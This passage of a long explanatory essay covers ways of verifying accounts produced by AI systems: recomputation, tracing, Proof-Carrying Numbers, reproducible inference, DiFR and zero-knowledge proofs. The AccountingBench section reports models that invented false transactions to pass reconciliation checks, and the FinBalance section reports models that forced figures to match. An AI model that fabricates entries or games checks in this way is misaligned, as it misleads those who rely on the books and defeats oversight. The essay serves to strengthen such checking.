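| 12,000 machines × 0.03 | 360 | 374.4 | 4% | 4.0% |
| Previous result × £40 | £14,400 | £15,575 | 4% | 8.2% |
| Previous result × 1.10 | £15,840 | £17,818 | 4% | 12.5% |
| Previous result × 1.25 | £19,800 | £23,163 | 4% | 17.0% |

A checker with a 5% tolerance would pass all four steps because each is only 4% too high, but the errors compound to make the provision about 17% too high (1.04^4 ≈ 1.17). To keep the result of four multiplications within 5%, the tolerance for each step would have to be about 1.2%.

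Subtraction can make a percentage error much larger. A company with revenue of £1,000,000 and costs of £950,000 makes a profit of £50,000. If an account overstates the costs by 4%, at £988,000, the calculated profit is £12,000, which is 76% too low.

Xie and colleagues justify their 5% tolerance by pointing to auditing, where differences below 5% of a figure such as earnings often count as too small to matter. But auditors apply such thresholds to the effect of errors on the finished accounts, not to each multiplication. The exact tolerance makes little difference to FinChain's purpose, which is to rank answers roughly as experts would. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.64 with a tolerance of 5% and 0.59 with a tolerance of 75%. For an account, it seems better to allow only for the rounding that the record states, because a multiplication done by a computer should not be off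 by 4%.

### Errors in longer accounting chains

In *FinMaster*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks closer to bookkeeping. They simulated five types of company and asked models to turn the transactions into financial statements. Models such as OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4.1 were right on 40–60% of the basic items. Accuracy fell below 20% on calculations with several steps and to 3% on whole statements. More transactions also lowered accuracy. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on accounting tasks fell from 21% with 200 transactions to 15% with 400.

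The four types of failure that Jiang and colleagues found in o3-mini's reasoning show how much a checker can expect from recomputing:

- The model calculated a closing cash balance of 5,082,632.85 but reported 5,072,632.85. Recomputing exactly reveals this at once, but a 5% tolerance would hide it.
- It reported a return on assets of −9.55% when its own figures give −9.56%. Recomputing reveals this too, though it hardly matters.
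- It left transfers from the bank out of the cash balance. Its subtraction was correct, so recomputing the step reveals nothing. Comparing the cash and bank accounts would, because money left one and never arrived in the other.
- It counted interest due to the company as revenue from the main business. The addition was correct and the accounts could still balance. Only someone who knows what belongs in that line would notice.

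The study doesn't report how common each type was, but *Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. Misunderstood accounting principles and gaps in the models' knowledge of concepts together caused more than half of the errors. These mistakes often spread through the rest of the calculation, while slips in bookkeeping procedure tended to stay in one place. However, the paper tested old models. GPT-4, which OpenAI first released in 2023, got only 16.58% of the accounting questions right, and GLM-4, a Chinese model, got 21.78% right. GLM-4 also graded GPT-4's answers on the paper's arithmetic test, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figures.

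Newer models probably make fewer arithmetic errors, so errors of principle may now be a larger share of the total, which is consistent with the MBABench-2.0 results. Recomputing is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and models still make some arithmetic errors.

### AI checkers and the wrong step

An ordinary program should recompute any formulas in the record. *SymStep* (2026) gives a small example of the benefit. On six financial problems, a model got four right when it answered directly, five when it wrote out its steps, and all six when a symbolic program verified the steps.

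AI checkers are more useful when an account is partly in prose, or when the question is whether a formula makes sense. In one common test of such checkers, a model reads a solution split into numbered paragraphs and must return the number of the first paragraph that contains an error, or −1 if there is none. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces the instructions for such a test.

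Finding the first wrong step is hard even in simple algebra. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on linear equations, where a program can label every step valid or invalid with certainty. Models that did well on textbook solutions often failed on valid but unusual ones, especially when they had to find the first invalid step. Such a checker might reject the £1.20-per-machine calculation because it doesn't include a number of claims, as the usual method would. Further training reduced the problem for some models more than others. Taking the majority verdict from several runs could make results worse when the model repeated the same mistake.

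The best evidence on whole financial documents comes from He, Gu and colleagues (2026). In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, they inserted 4,123 errors into 973 mostly Chinese documents, such as research reports and contracts, and asked models to pick out the faulty sentence and name the type of error. GPT-4o scored highest among the models, with an F1 of 48.3%, compared with 63.6% for people. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct.

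The two shares are more informative than the combined score. On errors of financial reasoning, such as a growth rate in the text that contradicts a table, GPT-4o found 57% of the errors and people found 44%. But only 28% of GPT-4o's alarms were correct, compared with 85% of people's. At those rates, GPT-4o would raise about 200 alarms to find 57 errors, and roughly 145 of the alarms would be false. Some of these "false" alarms may have been real errors with the wrong label, since the scoring required GPT-4o to both find an error and label it correctly. A checker can dismiss a false alarm about a calculation in seconds by recomputing the step, but an alarm that requires reading two contracts takes longer to settle.

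GPT-4o also wrote the inserted errors, which experts then filtered, so its score may not apply to errors from other sources. The model is old, and current ones probably do better. Long documents may still be a problem, though, since scores fell from 40.2% to 16.7% as documents grew from about 2,500 words to 50,200. Errors may also be harder to find in careful accounts. In Jiang and colleagues' auditing tasks, models did worse when the records contained only one error than when they contained several, perhaps because a single wrong entry looks much like the correct ones around it.

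Even an accurate checker can miss errors if it is given the wrong material. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that judged all 42 of its test cases correctly but failed in use, because the model under test passed it the wrong subproblems and it never received the final answer. Similarly, a checker asked only whether 300 × £48 is £14,400 would correctly confirm the sum, even if the warranty provision were wrong. The checker should therefore get the full record and the published figure, rather than a list of sums chosen by the producer's AI system.

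## Tracing the inputs to evidence outside the account

Recomputing the warranty provision does not show whether the company really sold 12,000 machines. To find out, the checker has to compare the account with evidence outside it, such as delivery notes, bank statements and customers' records. This is called tracing, and the result depends on where the checker starts.

### Starting from the figure or from the evidence

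A checker tests existence by taking a sale from the ledger and looking for its delivery note, and tests completeness by taking a delivery note from the haulage firm's files and looking for the sale in the ledger.

The calculation record is very helpful for checking existence, because it lists a source for each input. It hardly helps with checking completeness, because a missing sale has no line to trace.

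Suppose the company also sold 2,000 machines in June through a distributor. A salesperson recorded those sales in a separate file, which the AI system never received.

| | Account as drafted | With the distributor's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Machines sold | 12,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected claims at 3.0% | 360 | 420 |
| Provision at £40 per claim | £14,400 | £16,800 |

The provision is £2,400 too low, yet every displayed step is correct. The checker could trace all 12,000 machines to genuine deliveries and find nothing wrong, so testing more of the ledger's lines wouldn't reveal the error.

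The record's one clue is the source listed for Step 1, "Sales ledger, June 2026". A checker who knows the business can ask whether that ledger covers every way the company sells machines, but an outsider may not know that the distributor exists.

A total worked out from records that the sales department doesn't keep is more reliable. If the factory began June with no stock, built 15,000 machines and still has 1,000 in the warehouse, 14,000 have left, but only 12,000 of them are in the sales ledger. The other 2,000 may have an innocent explanation, such as the distributor holding machines it hasn't bought, but the company now has to give one. The repair log provides another check. If the distributor's machines fail as often as the others, about one repair in seven will be on a machine whose serial number is not in the sales ledger.

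An omission can also affect the failure rate. Suppose last year's ledger also missed one machine in seven, while the repair log covered all of them. The company would divide the full number of repairs by too few machines and get 3.5% instead of 3.0%. Applied to 12,000 machines, this gives 420 claims and £16,800, which is the right provision. If somebody then adds the missing 2,000 machines without changing the rate, the provision rises to £19,600. A checker who finds an omission should therefore look for the same one in the other inputs before anyone corrects the total.

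### AccountingBench

An AI system that keeps the books can leave out real transactions and invent others to cover the gap. One example comes from AccountingBench, a test by Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), Penrose used one year of financial data from a real software subscription company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books month by month, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a human accountant.

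After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Errors then built up in every model's books until overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, struggled to correct them later, and stopped trying once enough errors had accumulated.

The models still kept passing their reconciliation checks, which compare the books with other records. A Hacker News discussion copied on the news-reading site frontpage quotes Penrose's explanation that models can pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones". Penrose had explicitly told them not to. The models could write Python programs and use them immediately, so a lack of tools doesn't seem to be the reason.

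Suppose the coffee-machine company pays £1,200 for 30 repairs in July and the AI system fails to record the payment. The ledger now shows £50,000 in the bank, while the bank statement shows £48,800. The system could make the two balances agree by adding a £1,200 payment for office supplies, where a careful bookkeeper would look for the missing payment. The provision would then stay at £14,400, although the repairs should have reduced it to £13,200.

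Tracing can expose the false payment whether the checker starts from the ledger or from the invoices. The office supplies entry has no supplier's invoice, and the repair firm's invoice has no matching ledger entry. The reconciliation would not expose it, because the model chose the false payment to make the accounts reconcile.

AccountingBench covers one company and models from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages are probably a poor guide to current systems. The way the models passed the checks is more worrying, because it doesn't depend on weak arithmetic. A more capable model should get stuck less often, but when it does, it could invent a more plausible payment.

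### Later tests of AI bookkeeping

Later studies have tested related skills on newer models, though none repeats AccountingBench. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether a model can trace its own figures. They gave six models bundles of invoices, contracts and bank statements, and asked for ledger entries that cited the documents behind them. The documents are synthetic and cleaner than real ones, although finance professionals found samples of the bundles acceptable.

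On a subset of 143 bundles, Google's Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries that had the right account and amount. An entry failed if its list of documents differed at all from the correct list, so some of the failed citations would still lead a checker to the right invoice. Stronger instructions to cite carefully reduced the error rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points, which suggests that the model had trouble choosing between similar documents. A checker therefore can't assume that a document cited in the source column supports the entry, even if the figure is right.

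Omissions were common too. On the 480 bundles without a planted contradiction, Gemini left out 1,033 entries, added 584 that didn't belong and made 202 arithmetic errors. Missing entries were about five times as common as arithmetic errors, which are the errors recomputing is best at finding. xAI's Grok 4.3 submitted only 40% of the expected entries, but its balance sheets were largely consistent with the entries it did submit, so comparing the two would not have revealed that entries were missing.

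Another 230 bundles contained documents that contradicted each other, and the correct response was to report the contradiction and leave the balance sheet blank. In a further experiment, Tumpati and colleagues compared each model's balance sheet with the model's own entries, told the model the differences and let it revise once. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models they tested. However, the share of contradictions identified correctly fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 17 points for Qwen 3 235B. Gemini's fall of 13 points could be due to chance.

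This looks like a milder version of what happened in AccountingBench. A model given only the fact that two figures differ tends to make them match. It therefore seems wise to let an AI bookkeeper leave a difference unexplained, for example on a line labelled "unreconciled", and to show that line to the checker.

Moriarity (2026) describes some informal precautions of this kind in *Claude is my accountant now*. When he gave Claude his business's 2025 records, he offered to answer its questions and told it to write down its decisions and the reasons for them. The business has one bank account and one account with Stripe, a payments company. Most of the money must therefore appear on one of two statements, which makes completeness unusually easy to check.

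*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of month-end work, has 160 tasks for ten invented companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the marking criteria on average. No model fully completed more than 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts. The tasks are harder than ordinary bookkeeping because Benchek and colleagues chose them partly for low scores by three leading models. The results should be read with some caution because Ramp, a company with its own AI accounting product, helped to build the test, though software designed to resemble Ramp's improved scores by only 1.2 points on average.

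Two records can agree because both omit the same item. In one practice task, a law firm keeps a ledger of costs it has advanced for clients, and the balance should match the corresponding account in its main books. Both showed $0.00, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 concluded that they reconciled and needed no adjustment. But the firm had charged $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees to its own expenses when they belonged in the account for client advances. The model had retrieved the bills but never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the cost.

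Evidence can also be genuine but fail to support the entry that cites it. In another task, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted. It relied on a programme director's report, but the release needed the donor's written authorisation. A checker who confirmed only that the report existed would have passed the entry.

*APEX-Accounting* grades final answers, so it doesn't measure whether an outsider could follow the steps. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) is more realistic because it uses real books instead of invented ones. A model receives the evidence for one cryptocurrency transaction and must produce the entry that the organisation posted, with seven organisations' ledgers as the answer key. It is a weak test of completeness, because a transaction that an organisation forgot to post has no entry in the answer key.

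### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Even if the ledger is correct, an AI system can copy a number from it wrongly. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a way to check this automatically. Solatorio works at the World Bank, and his main example is a chatbot that answers questions about economic statistics. Applied to the warranty account, the method would work like this:

1. The company's database sends the AI system a structured claim. It contains an identifier (A17), the quantity (machines sold), the organisation, the period (June 2026), the value (12,000), the unit (machines) and notes such as the version of the data.
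2. The AI system writes its text and puts a tag around each number that it takes from the database. The tag contains the claim's identifier.
3. The program that displays the text looks up claim A17 and compares the tagged number with the stored value. This verifier is ordinary code and runs outside the AI model.
4. If the numbers match under a stated policy, the program displays a mark next to the number, with details of its source. If they don't match, it displays a warning. A number without a tag gets no mark.

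The policy defines what counts as a match. It can require exact equality, allow rounding to a given number of decimal places, or accept equivalent forms such as "12K". It can also allow a margin if the text includes a word such as "about". The number must then lie within v ± max(δ, ρ|v|), where v is the stored value, δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a proportional one. With δ = 50 machines and ρ = 1%, the margin around 12,000 is 120, the larger of 50 and 120, so any number from 11,880 to 12,120 is accepted after "about".

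Suppose the policy allows exact matches and this margin:

| Text | Tag | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 machines | A17 | Verified mark |
| About 11,900 machines | A17 | Verified mark |
| 11,900 machines | A17 | Warning |
| 12,000 machines | None | No mark |
| A provision of £14,400 | None | No mark |

The main guarantee is that a number gets a mark only if it matches a stored claim under the policy. The AI system can't fake the mark by typing a tick or the word "verified", because the display program ignores these when assigning marks. Making a policy stricter can remove marks but never add them. These guarantees follow from the design, provided the code works. It is less clear how many marks a reader would see, because that depends on how reliably models add tags. Solatorio mentions encouraging early experiments but gives no figures.

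The rounding policy has a loophole, because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. Suppose the database gives a failure rate of 2.6% and the text gives 3.4%. Both round to 3%, so the 3.4% would get a mark under a policy of rounding to whole percentages. The provision would be £12,480 at 2.6% and £16,320 at 3.4%. The verifier could avoid this by rounding only the stored value and requiring the text to match the result.

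The verifier also doesn't check the sentence around the number. If the AI system writes "12,000 machines returned" with tag A17, the number gets its mark, although claim A17 is about machines sold. The same happens if it writes "12,000 machines sold in May". A reader could notice the error by opening the source details, but many will presumably see the mark and move on. Solatorio warns that people may take the marks as a guarantee that the whole answer is correct.

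PCN guarantees that a number matches a chosen source, but the source may be wrong. If the database lacks the distributor's sales, 12,000 gets a mark even though the company sold 14,000 machines. PCN also doesn't yet cover numbers that the AI system calculates, such as the £14,400, though Solatorio suggests extending it to simple calculations on stored claims. The company could store the £14,400 as a claim, but then the mark would show only that the number matches the company's own record. PCN would be most useful to an outside party when a body other than the company, such as a national statistics office or a bank, controls the data.

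### Fabricated evidence

Tracing is only as reliable as the evidence it leads to. Since 2025, widely available image generators have been able to make a convincing receipt in seconds, complete with a logo, creases and a plausible reference number. Forging receipts used to take some skill and time, so documenting 500 invented sales was a lot of work. An AI system can now produce all 500 delivery notes to match the ledger. The models in AccountingBench invented transactions, and a model with an image generator could in principle also forge the documents to support them.

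Inspecting the documents more closely is a weak defence against forgery, so it is usually better to get evidence that the company had no opportunity to make or change. A checker can test whether the items on a receipt add up to its total, or whether the shop was open that day, but a forger can run the same tests first. A forger can also keep generating images until one passes detection software.

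#### Asking the other party

The most direct way to check an input is to ask the bank, customer or supplier, which auditors call confirmation. The checker should find the contact details independently, then send the request and receive the reply directly, since anyone who forged a delivery note could otherwise forge the reply too.

The wording of the question affects how reliable the answer is. If the checker asks a retailer, "Did you buy 500 machines in June?", a busy clerk may say yes without looking, or may not bother to mention that the real number was 700. If the checker asks, "How many machines did you buy in June?", the clerk has to look it up, though fewer people may reply because it takes more work.

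Confirmation can test completeness only if the checker asks the right people. If the checker writes only to customers in the sales ledger, they will miss a distributor the ledger leaves out. The checker should therefore take the list of customers from another source, such as signed contracts, last year's customer list or the haulage firm's delivery addresses.

A customer's reply isn't conclusive either, because the customer may be mistaken or may be helping the company deceive people. A bank can confirm that £200,000 arrived from the distributor, but not that the money was for coffee machines.

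#### Signed and hashed records

Digital signatures can automate some of this checking. A bank can sign each statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. If the company changes a balance from £48,800 to £50,000, the signature no longer matches. The checker must get the public key from the bank, because the company could otherwise forge the statement and supply its own key. A valid signature does not prove that the contents are true, since the repair firm could sign an invoice for work that it never did.

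Many businesses won't sign their records, but a company can still make later changes to a record detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing one character of the file almost certainly produces a different hash. Suppose the company sends its auditor a hash of the repair log every evening. The hash reveals nothing about the repairs, but at the end of the year the auditor can recalculate each evening's hash from the log and check that it matches. If somebody deleted 50 repairs from the log in December to lower the failure rate, the earlier hashes won't match.

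A hash that the company calculates in December shows only that the file existed in December, and the company could have invented the whole log the day before. The company also has to send the hash to someone else, because otherwise it could change the log and replace the hash. Even a hash sent as soon as the log was written doesn't show that the entries are true or that every repair was logged.

Solatorio suggests adding signatures and Merkle proofs to PCN. A Merkle proof lets someone verify that one line belongs to a large table without seeing the rest. The company calculates a hash for each line, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, which it publishes. For a ledger with one line for each of 12,000 machines, this takes 14 rounds. To prove that a machine is in the ledger, the company supplies its line and at most 14 hashes, which anyone can use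 to recalculate the published hash.

Customers can help check that the ledger is complete. The distributor knows the serial numbers of the 2,000 machines it bought, and can ask the coffee-machine company for proof that any one of them is in the ledger. The company can't provide it, because those machines were not in the ledger when it published the hash. But the distributor has to ask, and it has little reason to care whether the company has set aside enough for repairs.

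## Re-running the work

Even if the arithmetic is correct and the inputs match outside evidence, the £14,400 may not have come from the program that the company handed over. Someone could have used an earlier version or typed over the result. The checker can find out by running the saved program again on the saved data. It is usually unnecessary to rerun the AI model that wrote the program, which costs more and may give a different answer each time.

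### Running the saved program

Suppose the AI system wrote the warranty calculation as a short program instead of a spreadsheet. The program also simulates 1,000 possible years, giving each machine a 3% chance of failing, to estimate a repair bill that only one year in twenty would exceed. That bill is about £15,600. To reproduce both figures, the checker needs five things from the calculation record:

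- The data as they stood when the program ran. If customers return another 200 of June's machines by August, the live ledger will show 11,800 machines and the program will give £14,160. The checker then can't tell whether the program or the data changed.
- The exact code, with its hash.
- The versions of the libraries, which are the ready-made functions that the program borrows. One library may round a failure rate of 3.05% to 3.0% and another to 3.1%, which changes the provision by £480.
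- The random seed, a number that determines every "random" draw in the simulation. Without it, the £15,600 will typically move by £40 or £80 from one run to the next.
- The environment, such as the operating system and its settings. A sale at 11.30 p.m. on 30 June in London is a July sale on a server set to Tokyo time.

The easiest way to preserve the last few items is to use a container, a package that contains a program and the libraries and settings it needs. *EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for re-running language models, and tells operators to identify a container by its hash and not by a label such as "latest". This is good advice for any program, because someone can later attach the same label to different contents.

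The checker confirms the hashes, disconnects the computer from the network so that the program can't fetch newer data, runs the program and compares every intermediate result with the record. If any results differ, the first mismatch shows where to look.

A recorded seed may not be the first one the company tried. Someone who ran the simulation with 100 seeds and kept the lowest result could report a bill roughly £120 too low, and the checker would still reproduce it exactly. The checker can prevent this by choosing the seed.

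Re-running the program is enough to check most reported figures. The £14,400 depends on the program and the data, so it doesn't matter whether the AI model would write the same program tomorrow. The re-run takes seconds on an ordinary computer, and the checker doesn't need access to the model, which its developer may have withdrawn by then.

Re-running the calculation is not enough when the model's own judgement is part of it. Suppose that last year the company sold 10,000 machines and received 420 free-text repair notes. The AI model read each note and decided that 300 of the repairs fell under the guarantee, which gives the 3.0% failure rate. If a second run counts 306, the rate rounds to 3.1% and the provision rises to £14,880. The company should save the model's 420 decisions as data, so that the checker can re-run everything after them and read some of the notes. But a checker who wants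 to know whether the stated model made those decisions has to check the model itself.

### Why the model's answer can change

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate. Many systems that use language models choose each token, which is a word or part of a word, partly at random. Fixing the random seed or always choosing the highest-scoring token removes this source of variation, but the output can still differ.

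The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In double precision, the usual format for spreadsheets, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Language models usually store numbers in 16-bit formats, which are much less precise, and each token requires a huge number of additions.

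Adding the numbers in a fixed order would give the same result each time, but servers change the order depending on how busy they are. To save money, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. Its graphics processors (GPUs) may then divide a long sum into parts, add up the parts at the same time and combine the subtotals. The best way to divide the sum depends on the size of the batch. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the order of addition for the same request can therefore vary between runs, depending on which other requests arrive with it.

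Most of these differences are too small to matter, except when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose the model is about to write that a repair falls "within" or "outside" the guarantee, and the scores are 8.7501 and 8.7500. A change of 0.0002 in one score can reverse the choice. The chosen word then becomes part of the text the model continues from, so the explanation that follows will be different too.

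Gond and colleagues measured this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then ran them again on a server handling six requests a second. In most cases the first few hundred tokens were identical, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. But after the first different token, most pairs of answers had almost no matching tokens at the same positions. Larger models vary too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, although it always took the highest-scoring token.

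So a different answer on the second run doesn't show that the company lied about the first. The difference may still matter, since six repair notes are enough to change the provision by £480.

### Making the output repeat

The most direct remedy is batch-invariant computation, which uses the same order of addition for every batch size. It loses some of the speed of batching because a fixed order isn't efficient for every batch. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, both offer it.

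LLM-42 lets the server generate tokens in the ordinary way and checks them afterwards. Once the server has a few dozen new tokens, it feeds them through the model again in a group of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the replay produces the same tokens, the server sends them to the user. If, for example, the third token differs, the server keeps the first two, takes the third from the replay, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the intermediate results it had stored for those tokens, because small differences in them could change later tokens.

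Larger groups use the GPU more efficiently, but a mismatch in one wastes more tokens. In tests by Gond and colleagues, the server had to generate 7% more tokens with groups of 32 and 46% more with groups of 256. The researchers therefore replay small groups from several requests together.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that the existing deterministic modes don't always work. They compared the scores for every possible next token, bit for bit, while varying the batch, the way the prompt was split and the reuse of stored results. This is stricter than comparing the text, since scores can differ slightly without changing any word. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang matched every time. On Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every type of test.

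Vosti chooses its GPU programs before any request arrives and never changes them in response to load. A computer-checked proof shows that scheduling and stored results can't change the inputs to a request's calculation. A separate automated analysis shows that each GPU program performs the same operations in the same order for that request, whatever else is in the batch. The proof for the main software is about 65,000 lines long, while the software itself is 14,000. Vosti also passed all 5,488 bit-for-bit comparisons on seven models. The guarantee depends on the compiler and the GPU working as assumed, and so far it covers only one GPU at a time.

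EigenAI, a commercial platform, fixes the type of GPU, the drivers and the order of addition. The operator signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and anyone who doubts the output can ask for a re-run. If the two outputs differ by even a single byte, the operator loses money it has deposited. Ribeiro Alves and colleagues report that 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs matched exactly. None of the runs on an older GPU, the A100, matched the H100 results. They also traced some mismatches during testing to faulty memory.

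| Method | Measured cost | Conditions for a match |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 24–36% fewer tokens per second | Depends on the model and settings |
| LLM-42 | 2% fewer tokens per second when 1 request in 11 needs it; up to 11% of tokens recomputed when all do | Same model and a consistent GPU setup |
| Vosti | Generates tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but is slower than vLLM's ordinary mode | Same model, software and GPU type |
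| EigenAI | 1.8% longer to answer | Same GPU type and software |

These figures come from different models and machines, so they don't show which method adds the least overhead. EigenAI's 1.8% is surprisingly low next to the overhead of SGLang's mode, and it comes from the company that sells the service. SGLang's mode can also add much more overhead when few users need it. In one test by Gond and colleagues, one request that needed repeatable output forced ten others into the slower mode, and the server's throughput fell by 56%.

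All four methods require the company to have used the right setup from the start, which is the main difficulty for an outside checker. If an ordinary commercial service sorted the repair notes in July, nobody can recreate the exact batches in October.

### Checking a run that doesn't match exactly

DiFR tolerates small differences and checks for large ones. The provider (whoever runs the model) must share its random seed with the checker, who also needs a copy of the model. A common way to choose a token at random is to add random noise to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. With the seed, the checker can recreate that noise.

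Suppose the checker gets these totals for the next word:

| Word | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| within | 5.000 | 0.300 | 5.300 |
| outside | 4.900 | 0.395 | 5.295 |
| unclear | 2.900 | 0.200 | 3.100 |

The checker would choose "within". If the provider wrote "outside", the gap is 5.300 − 5.295 = 0.005, which rounding could easily explain. If it wrote "unclear", the gap is 2.2, which rounding can hardly explain. The DiFR score for each token is this gap, capped at a maximum, and is zero when the words match. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with scores from runs known to be honest.

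Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. They also tried several forms of cheating and error, such as storing the model's weights (its learned numbers) in 4 bits each, which saves money but makes the model less accurate. DiFR detected the 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting subtler compression of the model's stored intermediate results typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

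The method was less reliable when honest providers used different kinds of GPU, because the checker had to tolerate larger gaps. For one of the three models, the standard version missed both a small change in the amount of randomness and a bug that occasionally chose at random between the top two tokens. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps solved most of this problem.

If the model gave a one-word answer for each repair note, the checker would have only about 420 tokens. That might be enough to detect a heavily compressed model but probably not a subtle change. DiFR also doesn't measure how much a changed word affects the account. Writing "outside" instead of "within" adds almost nothing to the DiFR score, but it removes a claim from the failure rate. The checker could list the notes where the two words were nearly tied and ask a person to read them.

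A variant needs far fewer tokens, but the provider must also send a compressed copy of some of the model's internal numbers. This variant detected 4-bit compression from only two tokens. It can't show that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and send the resulting numbers.

Checking a finished text should take fewer computing resources than writing one. A model has to write one token at a time, because each depends on the last, while a checker already has the whole text and can process every position at once. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use this in a system where strangers run models for each other, and estimate that checking takes about 1% of the resources that writing does. Their own timings suggest about 2.6%, since writing took 1,278 milliseconds in their test and checking took 33.

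Even 2.6% may be too low for a busy server. Karvonen and colleagues say that processing a finished text typically handles three to five times as many tokens per second as writing, so checking would take 20–33% as long as writing. The estimates probably differ because of server load. A GPU that writes one answer at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, which makes checking look very fast by comparison. Less time is wasted when the GPU writes many answers together.

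Like the DiFR variant, VeriLLM compares the model's internal numbers and allows for rounding. When Wang and colleagues ran the same model on a gaming GPU and a Mac, 1,240 of 3,584 numbers matched exactly, compared with only 29 when one side used a compressed model. VeriLLM also makes checkers reveal randomly chosen numbers to catch those who skip the work.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

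The methods so far assume that somebody can run the model on the original data. A bank that relies on the warranty provision may have no right to see the repair notes, which contain customers' names, and the model's developer may keep the weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof can show the bank that the stated model found 300 guarantee repairs in the stated notes, without revealing either. It works roughly as follows:

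1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, and the company publishes one to the notes. Like a hash, a commitment fixes the contents without showing them.
2. The party that runs the model, called the prover, also commits to every intermediate value in the calculation.
3. The prover turns the rule that each value must follow from earlier ones into equations between polynomials.
4. The proof tests these equations at random points, which the prover can't predict when making the commitments. Random masking hides the underlying values.
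5. The bank checks the results on an ordinary computer.

Testing random points works because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and there are 2^124 points to choose from, a false equation has less than one chance in 2^104 of passing.

Proving a model's computation is currently expensive, but affordable for small jobs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token run of a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Across its tests, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. If each repair note takes 50 tokens, proving the sorting of all 420 notes would cost about 33 cents. For an AI agent that used 10 million tokens to build a whole set of accounts, the proof would cost about $156 and keep the GPU busy for two and a half days, even if the work could be split into 4,096-token runs.

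The time needed to check a model's run has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds but checks only a sample of the calculation.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so he recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text. Solberg says each proof covers only one new token by default.

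Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because the proofs need exact arithmetic. This version's outputs can differ from those of the ordinary version that most people use. Sable's whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the ordinary version at only 86.3% of positions. If the company used the ordinary version in July, a proof made with the whole-number version wouldn't cover the company's decisions that month.

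Song's own system avoids this by proving random samples of the ordinary computation, with an allowance for rounding. At its default settings, however, a provider can skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. Such a check may be enough to catch a provider that uses a cheaper model, but it is a poor fit for accounts, where replacing one token can turn a 300 into a 360. Lowering the share that can be skipped or replaced from one half to one tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

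Secure hardware offers similar secrecy in a simpler way. The chip runs a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. It calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The bank checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published program. If both checks pass, the bank learns that a genuine chip ran that program, without seeing the notes. EigenAI uses this method for its re-runs, so someone can dispute an answer without seeing private data.

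The bank then has to trust the manufacturer. As Song points out, the guarantee depends on the manufacturer's keys, its built-in software and the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as timing. A proof depends only on mathematical assumptions and on software that the bank can run itself. Secure hardware should still need much less computation than a proof, because the chip runs the program directly instead of proving every step. Ribeiro Alves and colleagues don't report how much overhead the sealed area adds, as their 1.8% covers only the fixed order of addition.

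### Wrong methods also reproduce

All of these methods show, with varying certainty, that someone ran a stated computation, but not that it was the right computation. Qin and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that always returns zeros. Its output is perfectly repeatable, and it would satisfy their definition of determinism.

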